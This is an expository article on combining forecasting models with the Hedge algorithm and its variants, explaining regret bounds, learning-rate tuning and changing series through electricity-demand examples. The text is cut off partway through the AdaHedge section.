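# Combining forecasting models with exponentially weighted experts: Hedge and its discounted variants for changing series

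## Forecasting models as experts, and how a combination is judged

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. It is useful when a power company, a weather service or a central bank runs several models of one series and cannot tell in advance which will do best. The simplest combination is a plain average. A more elaborate one weights each model and revises the weights as the errors come in. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, gave the name Hedge to a rule that shrinks each model's weight exponentially with its errors. A later variant, dHEDGE, also gradually discounts old errors, so the weights can adapt when the best model changes.

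Forecasters still use rules of this family. In *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part I*, Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2025) combined temperature forecasts from several weather models using Hedge (also called the exponentially weighted average) and some related rules. The combined forecasts outperformed the individual ones.

### The prediction cycle

Take a town whose electricity demand three models forecast an hour ahead. One is the most accurate by day and another by night, and the remaining one is never the best at any hour. Call them the day model, the night model and the backup model. Each is an expert, meaning a black box that issues a forecast at every step. It may be a neural network or an engineer with a notebook, and it may stay fixed or go on learning, provided that its forecast is there before the outcome. Every hour then runs through the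 same cycle:

1. Each expert issues its forecast.
2. The combination issues its own forecast, computed from the experts' forecasts and the current weights. The weights are non-negative and, after normalisation, sum to one.
3. The outcome arrives.
4. A loss function turns each forecast and the outcome into a number, the loss, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
5. The weights change: the larger an expert's loss, the more its weight falls relative to the others.

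For the town, let the loss be the absolute error divided by 100 megawatts (MW), capped at 1. Suppose that one afternoon the day model has half the weight, the other two models have a quarter each, and demand turns out to be 600 MW.

| | Forecast (MW) | Error (MW) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day model | 610 | +10 | 0.10 |
| Night model | 550 | −50 | 0.50 |
| Backup model | 615 | +15 | 0.15 |
| Weighted average | 596.25 | −3.75 | 0.04 |

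The night model's weight now falls the most. Every expert gets a loss, even one with a weight close to zero, because all the forecasts are on record when the outcome arrives. Singla (2022), in *Online Learning for Full and Partial Feedback*, contrasts this with a row of slot machines, where the gambler sees only the result of the machine they just played. The slot machine problem is much harder, but forecasters seldom face it.

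### Where the first weights come from, and why they go stale

A forecaster can start with equal weights or set the initial weights from validation data, which are past data held out from the training of the experts. If the three models trained on the years up to 2023, their errors in 2024 give a fair first ranking. Their errors on the training years would make whichever model had come closest to memorising those years look more accurate than it is. However, Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018), in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*, warn that a model chosen as the single best may be accurate only on the validation sample and unreliable on new data.

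The trouble is partly chance and partly that the series may be non-stationary, meaning that its behaviour changes over time, so the ranking of the experts can change too. Weiss and colleagues give the example of one method that does well when a market is calm and another that does well when it is turbulent. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study of Singapore's GDP growth, moves away from fixed weights because breaks in the series can weaken any single fixed combination.

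The town's alternation of day and night is a mild case because it is predictable. A forecaster can keep one set of weights for the day hours and another for the night hours, and within each set the best model no longer changes. In *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012) similarly split Slovak electricity data into 24 series, one for each hour of the day. They did not do this with French data, partly because that data set was smaller and would have left too little data in each series.

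The first COVID-19 lockdown disrupted French electricity demand within days in March 2020, a change that calendar information could not have predicted. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) use this episode as a test in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, with seven models trained on data from 2012 to 2018 and then left unchanged. Retraining the models could not have corrected the forecasts immediately, because it needed data from after the break and there was hardly any yet, whereas the weights in a combination can start to change after a single bad forecast.

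### Mixing and picking

There are two ways to turn weights into a forecast. Mixing averages the experts' forecasts by weight, as in the table above. Picking uses only the forecast of the expert with the largest weight. In the town that afternoon, picking would have followed the day model and had a loss of 0.10, compared with 0.04 for mixing.

Mixing did better because the experts' errors had opposite signs and partly cancelled. The squared error of a weighted average exactly equals the weighted mean of the experts' squared errors minus the weighted mean of their squared distances from that average. In the example, the first term is 731 and the second is 717, which leaves 14, the square of the combined forecast's error of 3.75. Disagreement among the experts therefore helps, as long as it does not come with much larger errors.

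In *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, Fracarolli and Riezler (2026) compared picking models with mixing them on intensive-care records from five hospital databases. They had 14 models forecast up to 94 variables, such as heart rate and laboratory values, over the next 24 hours. Picking the best model for each variable cut the mean squared error by 3.8% on average against the best single model. Mixing the models, with weights fitted for each variable, cut it by 8.7%. The weights were fitted on validation data and then kept fixed, so the result supports mixing but doesn't test weights that change over time.

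A worse problem with picking, in principle, is that the model with the smallest total loss so far, the leader, can be the one about to do badly. Suppose that two models have the losses 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. After the first step, the leader always loses a full point on the next one. After 101 steps each model has lost about 50, and a forecaster who always followed the leader has lost about 100. An equal mixture would have lost about 50. Real series rarely behave this way. In *From Many Models, One*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2025) forecast quarterly growth in the United States and found following the leader among the most accurate of the rules they tried. When one expert is steadily ahead, the others add to a mixture's loss until their weights have shrunk.

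### Regret

To judge a combination one needs something to compare it with. An absolute standard will not do, since a loss of 0.2 per hour may be excellent for one series and hopeless for another. The usual measure is regret, the combination's total loss minus the total loss of the single expert that turned out best:

regret after T steps = (combination's total loss) − (smallest total loss of any one expert)

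Suppose that the town's models make the errors shown in the table in each of the twelve daytime hours, and that in each of the twelve night hours the day model is 40 MW too low, the night model 10 MW too high and the backup model 60 MW too low. Over 24 hours, their total losses are 6.0, 7.2 and 9.0 respectively. A combination with a total loss of 6.6 then has a regret of 0.6 relative to the day model, or 0.025 per hour. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that regret per step shrinks towards zero.

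In their proofs, Freund and Schapire, and Ballarin and colleagues, define the combination's loss as the weighted average of the experts' losses, which is 0.21 for the afternoon hour above. The averaged forecast itself had a loss of 0.04. With absolute or squared error, the loss of the averaged forecast is never higher than the weighted average of the losses, so a guarantee for the weighted average also covers the forecast the user sees.

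Singla's goal is for the combination to do about as well, on average, as the expert with the best record over the whole run, even though nobody could have named that expert beforehand. If the best expert is right 70% of the time, the combination should be right almost 70% of the time, though perhaps on different days. Singla rejects more ambitious goals. The combination can't be expected to be right every time, because all the experts may be wrong. Being right whenever at least one expert is right is hardly any easier. If ten experts guess by coin toss whether a price will rise or fall, at least one of them will be right 99.9% of the time, but there is nothing to learn from any of them.

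Low regret does not mean that the forecasts are good. If every expert has a loss of 0.9 every hour, a combination that also loses 0.9 has no regret. A weighted average also cannot leave the range its experts span, so when they all forecast too much demand, as can happen after a sudden drop, the average does too. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) report in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* that, across 28 pairs of data set and model, their combination was at worst 0.15% less accurate than the model they started from. They present this figure as a measurement that does not follow from the regret bound.

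### Three yardsticks

The best fixed expert is also a fairly easy benchmark when the best model changes over time. In the town example, the best fixed expert is the day model, which forecasts poorly for half of every 24 hours. Two other common benchmarks are harder to match. One is the best fixed weighted average, which uses a single set of weights chosen in hindsight. The other is the best sequence of experts with a limited number of switches, such as the day model until evening and then the night model.

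| Yardstick, chosen in hindsight | Town, total loss over 24 hours | French demand, typical error in gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed expert | 6.0 | 0.782 |
| Best fixed weighted average | 3.8 | 0.683 |
| Best sequence with few switches | 2.4 (one switch) | 0.534 (at most 50 switches) |

The town's best fixed average gives five sixths of the weight to the day model and one sixth to the night model, so that their errors cancel during the day. The French figures are from Devaine and colleagues, who used 24 models to forecast half-hourly demand on 320 days in 2007 and 2008. The error is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. Fifty switches over those 320 days is about one every six days, so the gain from switching in the French data has little to do with day and night.

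The 0.782 probably overstates how poorly the single models forecast. Some of the French experts abstained at times, and Devaine and colleagues scored each expert only on the steps where it issued a forecast. The experts happened to be more active when forecasting was difficult. Weighting the active experts equally gave 0.724, better than the best single expert.

Allowing more switches always makes the benchmark stricter, but past some point the gains come mostly from luck. With 100 switches the French figure falls to 0.474. With no limit it falls to 0.223, the result of choosing the best forecast for every half-hour after seeing the outcome. As the coin-tossing experts illustrate, no combination can be expected to match that, so a figure well above 0.223 does not necessarily indicate a poor combination.

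None of these yardsticks can be run live. Gaillard's *Compute oracle predictions*, part of the documentation for the forecasting package opera, describes them as oracles that need the whole data set in advance. In a worked example for opera, three models forecast weekly French electricity demand over 112 weeks. The best model had a root mean square error of 1,480, and the best fixed average had 1,440. A rule that updated its weights each week, using only past data, had 1,460. Its regret, counted in squared error, was therefore negative against the best single model but positive against the best fixed average, so a claim of low regret means little unless it names the yardstick. Negative regret against the best single model is possible because a mixture can be more accurate than every model in it.

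### Two lines of work

Forecast combination has two origins. In econometrics, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using weights based on past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. In the version that Weiss and colleagues describe, each weight is proportional to one over the model's mean squared error, so models with errors of 100 and 300 get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Weiss and colleagues also credit Crane and Crotty (1967) as co-founders. Computer scientists took up the problem later, as prediction with expert advice, in work by Vovk (1990) and by Littlestone and Warmuth (1994). Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority rule multiplies an expert's weight by a fixed factor after each mistake. Freund and Schapire extended it from right-or-wrong predictions to any bounded loss, illustrating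 it with a gambler who divides each race's stake among his friends according to how well they have been doing. The econometricians mostly asked whether a combination could beat its members, and treated the errors as random quantities with variances to estimate, whereas the computer scientists wanted a guarantee that it would never do much worse than the best member on any sequence of outcomes. Ballarin and colleagues are among those now bringing the two approaches together.

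A recent kind of model, the time-series foundation model, has given forecast combination new practical use. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to mean a model pretrained on series from many sources that users can apply to a new series without retraining. Kim and colleagues point out that providers often let users see such a model's forecasts but not its internal parameters. Weighting the forecasts can then improve the result without changing the model.

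## The Hedge update and its guarantee

The prediction cycle left open how far a weight should fall after a given loss. In Hedge, the forecaster multiplies each weight by β raised to the power of the expert's latest loss, where β, the learning factor, is a fixed number between 0 and 1. An expert with no loss keeps its weight. An expert with a loss of 1, the largest possible, keeps only the fraction β of it. With K experts the procedure runs as follows:

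1. Give each expert a weight of 1.
2. Normalise: divide each weight by the sum of all the weights.
3. Average the experts' forecasts with the normalised weights and issue the result.
4. Observe the outcome and work out each expert's loss.
5. Multiply each expert's weight by β^loss and go back to step 2.

Freund and Schapire start from weights of 1/K instead of 1, which makes no difference after normalisation. Their version also allows unequal starting weights, such as weights based on validation data.

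### A worked example

In this example, three experts, A, B and C, start with weights of 1, and β = 0.5. Their losses in the first step are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so their weights fall to 0.5^0.2 = 0.871, 0.5^0.5 = 0.707 and 0.5^0.9 = 0.536. The weights now sum to 2.114, so A's normalised weight is 0.871/2.114 = 0.412. The table continues the calculation for four steps. The combination's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses, as in Freund and Schapire's proof.

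| Step | Losses of A, B, C | Normalised weights used in the step | Combination's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.412, 0.335, 0.254 | 0.419 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.473, 0.335, 0.192 | 0.348 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.488, 0.300, 0.212 | 0.409 |
| Afterwards | Totals 0.9, 1.8, 2.8 | 0.554, 0.297, 0.149 | Total 1.709 |

C does badly except in the third step, where it has the smallest loss of the three. Its weight before normalisation still shrinks in that step, from 0.308 to 0.268, because any positive loss reduces a weight. But the other two weights shrink proportionally more, so C's share rises from 0.192 to 0.212.

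Over the four steps the combination loses 1.71 and the best expert, A, loses 0.9, so the regret is 0.81. Equal weights throughout would have lost 1.83, only 0.12 more, because four steps are too few for Hedge to improve much on a plain average.

### Only the total losses matter

Multiplying by β^0.2, β^0.2, β^0.3 and β^0.2 in turn is the same as multiplying once by β^0.9. An expert's weight is therefore β^L, where L is its total loss so far, and a forecaster needs to store only one running total per expert. The ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between the two totals. C's final total is 1.0 higher than B's, so C's weight is half of B's. If all the experts have the same loss in an hour, the normalised weights don't change.

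Much of the literature writes the same rule with a learning rate η, where β = e^(−η), or η = ln(1/β). The weight β^L becomes e^(−ηL). A β of 0.5 corresponds to an η of 0.693, and a β of 0.9 to an η of 0.105. *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (Lee, Toner and colleagues, 2025) describes the normalised weights as a softmax of the total losses. Many neural networks use the softmax function to turn scores into probabilities.

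Hedge needs only the experts' past losses to set its weights. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) also analyses a more complex rule, which weights each expert by a power of the combination's regret towards it and therefore needs the combination's own past losses as well.

The weights depend only on the experts' total losses, so the order of the losses does not matter. A would have the same weight after losses of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 as after 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, and a loss from the first hour of a run counts as much as one from the latest hour. This makes the proof below short, but it is also why Hedge performs poorly when the best expert changes.

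### The proof

The idea is easiest to see when each prediction is either right or wrong and one expert is never wrong. A forecaster can follow the majority of the remaining experts and drop every expert that errs. Each mistake by the majority removes at least half of the remaining experts, so with eight experts the forecaster makes at most three mistakes, however long the run. Real experts all err eventually, so this rule would soon leave none. Hedge instead reduces an expert's weight when it errs, and the sum of the weights replaces the number of remaining experts in the argument.

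The sum starts at K. Freund and Schapire show that it must fall whenever the combination has a loss, using the inequality

β^ℓ ≤ 1 − (1 − β)ℓ, for any loss ℓ between 0 and 1.

The right-hand side is a straight line joining the two ends of the curve on the left, and the curve sags below it. For β = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.5, the two sides are 0.707 and 0.75. Applying the inequality to every expert and adding up gives

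sum after a step ≤ sum before it × (1 − (1 − β) × combination's loss).

In the first step of the example, the combination's loss is 0.533, so the sum of the weights afterwards is at most 3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.533) = 2.2. The actual sum is 2.114. Each later step multiplies the bound by a similar factor. Because 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the final sum is at most K × e^(−(1−β)L), where L is the combination's total loss over all steps.

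There is also a floor. The sum includes the best expert's weight, which is β^L* if L* is that expert's total loss, and the other weights cannot be negative. The floor cannot lie above the ceiling, so

β^L* ≤ K × e^(−(1−β)L).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Freund and Schapire's bound:

L ≤ (ln(1/β) · L* + ln K) / (1 − β).

If the combination lost much more than the best expert, the sum of the weights would be smaller than the best expert's weight alone, which is impossible because no weight is negative. This argument holds however the losses arise, even if they are not random or independent, and Freund and Schapire allow an opponent to choose them after seeing the current weights.

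Freund and Schapire point out that the argument also works with any update factor between β^ℓ and 1 − (1 − β)ℓ. The floor only requires the factor to be at least β^ℓ, and the ceiling only requires it to be at most 1 − (1 − β)ℓ.

For the worked example the bound is (0.693 × 0.9 + 1.099)/0.5 = 3.44, about twice the actual loss of 1.71. Much of the slack comes from using A's weight, 0.536, as a floor for the sum of the weights, 0.967. Using the sum itself would have given 2.27. On a longer run in which A pulled further ahead, its weight would be nearly equal to the sum, and this part of the slack would almost disappear.

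### From a multiple of the best loss to a bound on regret

For β = 0.5, Freund and Schapire's bound is 1.39 times the best expert's loss plus 2 ln K. For β = 0.9, it is 1.05 times that loss plus 10 ln K. A larger β updates the weights more gently, which brings the combination closer to the best expert in the long run but makes the fixed term larger. Freund and Schapire prove that no algorithm can improve on both coefficients at once. The bound is most useful when one expert is nearly perfect. If the best of three experts has no loss, Hedge with β = 0.5 has a total loss of at most 2.2, however long the series is.

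With β fixed and a best expert that keeps making errors, however, the permitted regret grows in proportion to that expert's loss. A bound that grows more slowly needs a β suited to the length of the run, T. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi replace the straight-line inequality with one due to Hoeffding, by which the logarithm of the sum falls at each step by at least η times the combination's loss, less η²/8. Adding up the T steps and using the same floor gives

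regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large and a large η makes the second term large. The total is smallest at η = √(8 ln K / T), where

regret ≤ √(T ln K / 2).

In this tuned form of the guarantee, the learning factor η depends on T, which a forecaster may not know in advance, so choosing η takes more care than just applying the formula.

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, and Singla give a slightly simpler proof with a bound twice as large, √(2T ln K). At each step, the simpler proof uses only the fact that a squared loss is at most 1, whereas Hoeffding's inequality uses the spread of the losses around their average. Because numbers between 0 and 1 never have a variance above 1/4, Hoeffding's inequality makes the second term of the bound one quarter the size, which halves the bound after tuning.

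### The guarantee in numbers

For three experts the tuned bound is about 20 over 720 hours, or 30 days, which is 0.03 per hour. Over 24 hours it is 3.6, or 0.15 per hour. Whether that is good depends on how much the experts differ. In the town of the previous section, the day model, the night model and the backup model lose 6.0, 7.2 and 9.0 in every 24 hours. If the pattern repeats daily, the figures are these:

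| Length of run | Total loss of the day model, the best expert | The most that tuned Hedge can lose | Total loss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 6.0 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| 720 hours | 180 | 200 | 222 |
| 8,760 hours (a year) | 2,190 | 2,259 | 2,701 |

Over a single day the guarantee is useless, because it allows a loss of up to 9.6, while relying entirely on the backup model would lose 9.0. The guarantee becomes better than equal weights after about 160 hours, a little under a week, because equal weights have a regret of 1.4 per day throughout the run, while the bound on Hedge's regret per day keeps shrinking. Hedge's figures are for the worst case, and it may well do better than equal weights from the first day.

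Adding experts raises the bound slowly, because the bound depends on K only through its logarithm. Going from three experts to 300 raises the bound over 720 hours from 20 to 45. This is a reason to include a doubtful model if it might turn out to be the best.

No other rule could guarantee much better results for every kind of loss. Seldin explains this with experts whose losses are coin tosses, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every rule then loses T/2 on average, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. The best expert loses less than T/2 through luck, and for large K and T the average gap approaches √(T ln K / 2), which is exactly the tuned bound. With only three experts the gap is smaller, averaging about 11 over 720 tosses compared with the guarantee of 20, so there is some room for improvement but not much. Particular losses can allow more, and Freund and Schapire note that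 sharper results exist for several of the cases they cover, including squared error.

### Where convexity comes in

Everything so far concerns the weighted average of the experts' losses. With absolute or squared error the guarantee also covers the averaged forecast, because those loss functions are convex, which means that

loss of the averaged forecast ≤ weighted average of the losses

for every possible set of forecasts and outcome. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use this inequality at one point in their proof, to replace the second quantity with the first.

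A loss that counts only hits and misses is not convex. For example, a grid operator might record a loss of 1 whenever a forecast is more than 20 MW out and 0 otherwise. One expert always forecasts 560 MW and another always 640 MW, and demand alternates between those two values, so each expert is right half the time. With β = 0.5, both normalised weights stay between one third and two thirds, so the mixed forecast stays between 587 and 613 MW and misses every time. Its regret grows by an average of half a point per hour, even though the weighted average of the experts' losses still satisfies the theorem's bound.

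The town's own loss, the absolute error divided by 100 MW and capped at 1, has the same flaw once errors exceed 100 MW. Suppose one model is exactly right and another is 300 MW too high, with equal weights. The average forecast is 150 MW too high and has a loss of 1, but the weighted average of the losses is only 0.5.

The remedy is to divide by a number so large that the cap never applies, but a larger number weakens the guarantee. In Lee and colleagues' version of the theorem, the bound on total regret is L_max × √(T ln K / 2), where L_max is the largest possible loss. Over 720 hours with three experts, this comes to 2.8 MW per hour if the largest error is 100 MW and 8.3 MW per hour if it is 300 MW. A single model that occasionally produces an absurd forecast therefore weakens the guarantee for the whole combination. Limiting every forecast to a plausible range before scoring it avoids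 much of this weakening.

### Picking at random and picking the leader

When the loss is not convex, a forecaster can pick one expert at random at each step, using the normalised weights as probabilities. The expected loss then equals the weighted average of the experts' losses, so Freund and Schapire's bound applies to any bounded loss, including the grid operator's hits and misses.

Chance adds some variation around that expectation, but Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it adds no more than √(T ln(1/δ) / 2) to the bound. For 720 hours and a probability of 95%, that adds 33 to the 20. Their result holds even if the outcomes react to the forecaster's earlier picks, as market prices might.

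Always picking the expert with the largest weight has no such guarantee. If the starting weights are equal, that expert is the one with the smallest total loss, whatever the value of β, so the forecaster is following the leader and adjusting β does not help. Mixing also approaches follow-the-leader as β approaches 0, because even a small lead then gives one expert almost all the weight.

The two experts with alternating losses from the previous section illustrate the approach to that limit. From the second step onwards, the leader starts each step half a point ahead and then loses a full point. Hedge gives the leader a weight of 1/(1 + √β), so the combination loses 1/(1 + √β) at each of those steps. After 101 steps, the better expert has lost 50.

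| β | Leader's weight | Combination's total loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 51.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 58.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 91.2 | 41.2 |
| Follow-the-leader (β → 0) | 1 | 100.3 | 50.3 |

For β = 0.5, the bound (ln K)/η + ηT/8 is 9.8, so this sequence is close to the worst case for Hedge at that setting.

Singla states that every deterministic rule for picking a single expert has a regret proportional to T on some sequence. An opponent who knows the rule can work out which of two experts it will pick, then give that expert a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. After T steps the forecaster has lost T. The two experts have lost T between them, so the better one has lost at most T/2, and the regret is at least T/2. Picking at random avoids this because the opponent cannot foresee the draw. Mixing the experts' forecasts needs no randomness if the loss is convex, because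 the mixture's loss is then at most the weighted average of the experts' losses.

No opponent chooses electricity demand, however, and follow-the-leader has its own guarantee. In *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, De Rooij and colleagues (2013) prove that, for losses between 0 and 1, its regret is at most the number of times one expert overtakes another to become the leader. If the best expert takes the lead early and keeps it, the regret stops growing. In the worked example, A leads from the first step, and a forecaster who started with equal weights and then followed A would have lost 1.23, against Hedge's 1.71. De Rooij and colleagues regard Hedge's greater loss on easy data as a real weakness, and they set out to design a rule that keeps the worst-case guarantee without ever doing substantially worse than follow-the-leader.

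### When the best expert changes

All these bounds compare the combination with a single expert over the whole run, so a combination can nearly match that expert's total loss and still give useless forecasts for half the run.

Suppose that A has no loss in the first 360 hours and a loss of 1 in each of the next 360, and that B does the reverse. Each expert has a total loss of 360. With η tuned for 720 hours, which makes β about 0.92, Hedge loses about 8 in the first half, while its weights move to A. It loses about 352 in the second half, because B's total loss starts that half 360 higher than A's. Hedge's total loss is 360.5, so its regret against the best fixed expert is 0.5, far below the bound of 15.8. A forecaster who switched from A to B at the right moment would have lost nothing. Hedge's regret against that forecaster is 360.5, and it would double on a run twice as long.

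An expert may even be the best for a long final stretch and never regain a noticeable weight. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give an example with three equally long periods, which on a scale from 0 to 1 looks like this:

| Loss per step | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Expert B | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Expert C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

C is perfect throughout the third period, but it starts so far behind B that it recovers only a ninth of the deficit. Hedge therefore continues to rely on B. This is correct by the usual measure, since B has the smallest total loss over the whole run, but someone who needs a forecast in the third period would do better with C.

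Lee and colleagues attribute this slowness to Hedge treating old and recent losses equally. Their system combines a time-series foundation model with a small linear model, and it supplements Hedge with a second set of weights based only on recent losses.

The proof fails for the sequence "A until hour 360, then B" at the step that bounds the sum of the weights from below. A fixed expert's weight is part of the sum, so the sum can't fall below it. The sequence has no weight of its own, so its small loss gives no such bound.

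One fix is to treat every such sequence as an expert. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the guarantee then holds with the number of sequences in place of K. With three experts and at most one switch in 720 hours, there are 4,317 sequences, which raises the bound from 20 to 55. This bound is still useful if switching reduces the loss substantially. Following the town's alternation between day and night takes 59 switches in 30 days, which raises the bound to about 296. That is more than the total loss of the backup model, the worst of the three, which is 270 over the same period.

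## Choosing the learning factor

In Hedge, a gap of Δ between two experts' total losses multiplies the ratio of their weights by β^Δ, so the learning factor β determines how strongly a given gap affects the weights. The combination stays near a plain average long after one model has proved better if β is too close to 1, and follows whichever model happens to be ahead if β is too close to 0.

What counts as too close depends on the units of the loss. If a forecaster multiplies every loss by c, β^Δ becomes β^(cΔ), the same as using a learning factor of β^c with the original losses. On the other scale, multiplying the losses by c is the same as multiplying the learning rate η by c. With squared errors, a change of units can make c enormous. On the afternoon in the town when the day model was 10 MW out and the night model 50 MW out, the choice of unit has this effect:

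| Unit of the error | Squared errors, day and night models | Gap | Night model's weight relative to the day model's, β = 0.5 | β that would give a ratio of 0.847 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 0.01 and 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.847 | 0.5 |
| 1 MW | 100 and 2,500 | 2,400 | about 10^−722 | 0.99993 |

Published learning rates are hard to compare because they depend on the units of the errors. In their study of GDP growth, Ballarin and colleagues use η = 10,000. This looks so high because they measure growth as a difference of logarithms, so an error of one percentage point is about 0.01 and its square is about 0.0001. With errors in percentage points, the same setting would be η = 1.

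### Scaling the losses and handling outliers

The usual guarantees assume losses between 0 and 1. Dividing each loss by the largest physically possible loss always ensures this, but that maximum may be ten times larger than any loss that occurs. The weights would then adapt ten times more slowly than they could. The largest loss in the validation data is closer to the scale of the actual losses, but a later loss can exceed it.

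A forecaster can also subtract the hour's smallest loss from all the losses before scaling them. An amount that all the experts share cancels out of the normalised weights, so only the differences between their losses matter. Ballarin and colleagues therefore write the guarantee with S, the largest difference between two experts' losses in any one step, instead of the largest possible loss. The best constant rate is then √(8 ln K / T) / S. If three experts never differ by more than 0.1, the bound over 720 hours is 2 instead of 20. However, the forecaster doesn't know S until the run is over.

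Squared errors have no upper limit, so one bad hour can outweigh weeks of good forecasts. If the night model's data feed fails and it forecasts zero when demand is 600 MW, its loss is 36, with errors in units of 100 MW. With β = 0.5, its weight falls to about 10^−11 of what it was. Even if its loss is 0.1 lower than the other models' in every later hour, it needs about 360 hours to recover the lost weight, compared with about 10 if the loss were capped at 1.

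An outlier in the outcome also causes problems, even when no model is at fault. If two models forecast 610 and 615 MW and demand is 600 MW, their squared errors differ by 0.0125. If a blackout cuts demand to 200 MW, they differ by 0.41, or 33 times as much, although neither forecast accounted for the blackout. With absolute errors, the difference is 0.05 in both cases.

Capping the losses limits both problems but, as already described, the guarantee then no longer covers the averaged forecast. Ballarin and colleagues test a compromise in which they cap the losses only when updating the weights and judge the forecasts by the uncapped error. To set the cap, they draw 20,000 random pairs of growth figures from the training years, square the difference within each pair, and take the 95th or 99th percentile of the squared differences.

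### Known and unknown lengths

If the forecaster knows the number of steps T and the losses lie between 0 and 1, the constant rate η = √(8 ln K / T) from the previous section gives the smallest bound. A moderate error in η does little harm. If a run turns out four times as long as planned, or a quarter as long, η is twice or half its best value, and the bound is 25% larger than it would be with the best η.

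When T is unknown, the forecaster can use the doubling trick. It runs Hedge in phases of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, and starts each phase with equal weights and a learning rate tuned to the phase's length. The regret still grows only as √T, but each restart discards all past losses.

A smoother solution is to let the rate fall as η = 2√(ln K / t), where t is the current step. The regret is then at most √(T ln K) for every T, which is about 1.4 times the bound for a forecaster who knew T in advance. For three experts, the options compare as follows:

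| Hours | Best constant β | Its bound | Decreasing rate: β in that hour | Its bound | Bound with the doubling trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.55 | 3.6 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 12 |
| 720 | 0.90 | 20 | 0.92 | 28 | 68 |
| 8,760 | 0.97 | 69 | 0.98 | 98 | 237 |

With a changing rate η, the forecaster must recompute every weight as e^(−ηL) from the expert's total loss L, because multiplying the old weight by the latest factor would leave older losses at their old rates. A gap of constant size therefore matters less over time. A model that stays 5 points behind has 12% of the leader's weight after 24 hours and 68% after 720 hours.

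However, none of these rates makes the leader change sooner, because a model that has only recently become the best must still make up its whole deficit in cumulative loss.

The bounds in the table grow with T because they allow for the worst possible losses. Often one model is better on average, and Ballarin and colleagues analyse this case, building on work by Mourtada and Gaïffas. If the losses are random and independent from one step to the next, and the best expert's average loss is lower than every other's by at least d, then the expected regret of the decreasing rate is at most (5 ln K + 25)/d, however long the run. Follow-the-leader has a similar limit. For three experts and d = 0.1, the limit is 305 for the decreasing rate and 79 for follow-the-leader. The worst-case bound for the decreasing rate takes about 85,000 hours, nearly ten years, to reach 305, so it is tighter than the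 new limit for runs of ordinary length. In simulations, the regret was much less sensitive to d than these formulas imply.

### Trying several rates

Instead of using a worst-case formula, a forecaster may choose β by testing a grid of values, such as 0.99, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, on validation data. This is simple and often sensible, but how well it works depends on whether the validation period resembles the period that follows. If one model was the most accurate throughout validation, the smallest β in the grid will usually perform best there, but it will do badly if the most accurate model later keeps changing.

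Another possibility is to use all the rates at once. In *Opening the Black Box*, Luca Attolico does this for Singapore's GDP growth. The task is nowcasting, which means estimating growth in a quarter before the official figure is out. Attolico trained models ranging from penalised regressions to neural networks on about seventy variables, with nowcasts running from early 2017 to mid-2023, and a statistical test then removed the models that were clearly worse than the others. The combination has two layers:

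1. For each learning rate in a list, a separate Hedge combination weights the remaining models by their total squared errors.
2. A second Hedge rule treats these combinations as experts and weights them by their own total errors.

Most of the individual models had errors 40% to 60% lower than those of three standard benchmarks (a random walk, a simple autoregression and a dynamic factor model). Attolico reports that combining the strong models reduced the errors further. The 40% to 60% reduction came from the individual models, so it does not measure the benefit of using several rates. The combination probably also benefited from hindsight, because Attolico screened the models on their out-of-sample errors and replayed the weights afterwards. Although the thesis describes the rule as emphasising recent errors, its formula adds up all errors equally, so this is ordinary Hedge without forgetting.

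The second layer also needs a learning rate, so the user still has to choose one. The layer adds regret too. With ten rates, losses between 0 and 1 and a tuned second layer, the worst-case added regret is 5.5 over 26 quarters, or 0.21 per quarter. Over 8,760 hours, it is 0.011 per hour. Using many rates at once is therefore safer for long series than for short ones.

### AdaHedge

AdaHedge, which De Rooij and colleagues develop in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, sets the rate from the losses themselves. It relies on a quantity called the mix loss:

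mix loss = −(1/η) × ln(sum over the experts of weight × e^(−η × loss)).

The mix loss measures how much the sum of the weights shrinks in a step. It is never higher than the combination's loss, the weighted average of the experts' losses, and the two are equal when all the experts that have weight lose the same amount. At a fixed rate, the mix losses add up to at most the best expert's total loss plus (ln K)/η. This is the argument about the sum of the weights from the previous section in another form, and it leads to

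regret ≤ (ln K)/η + total gap,

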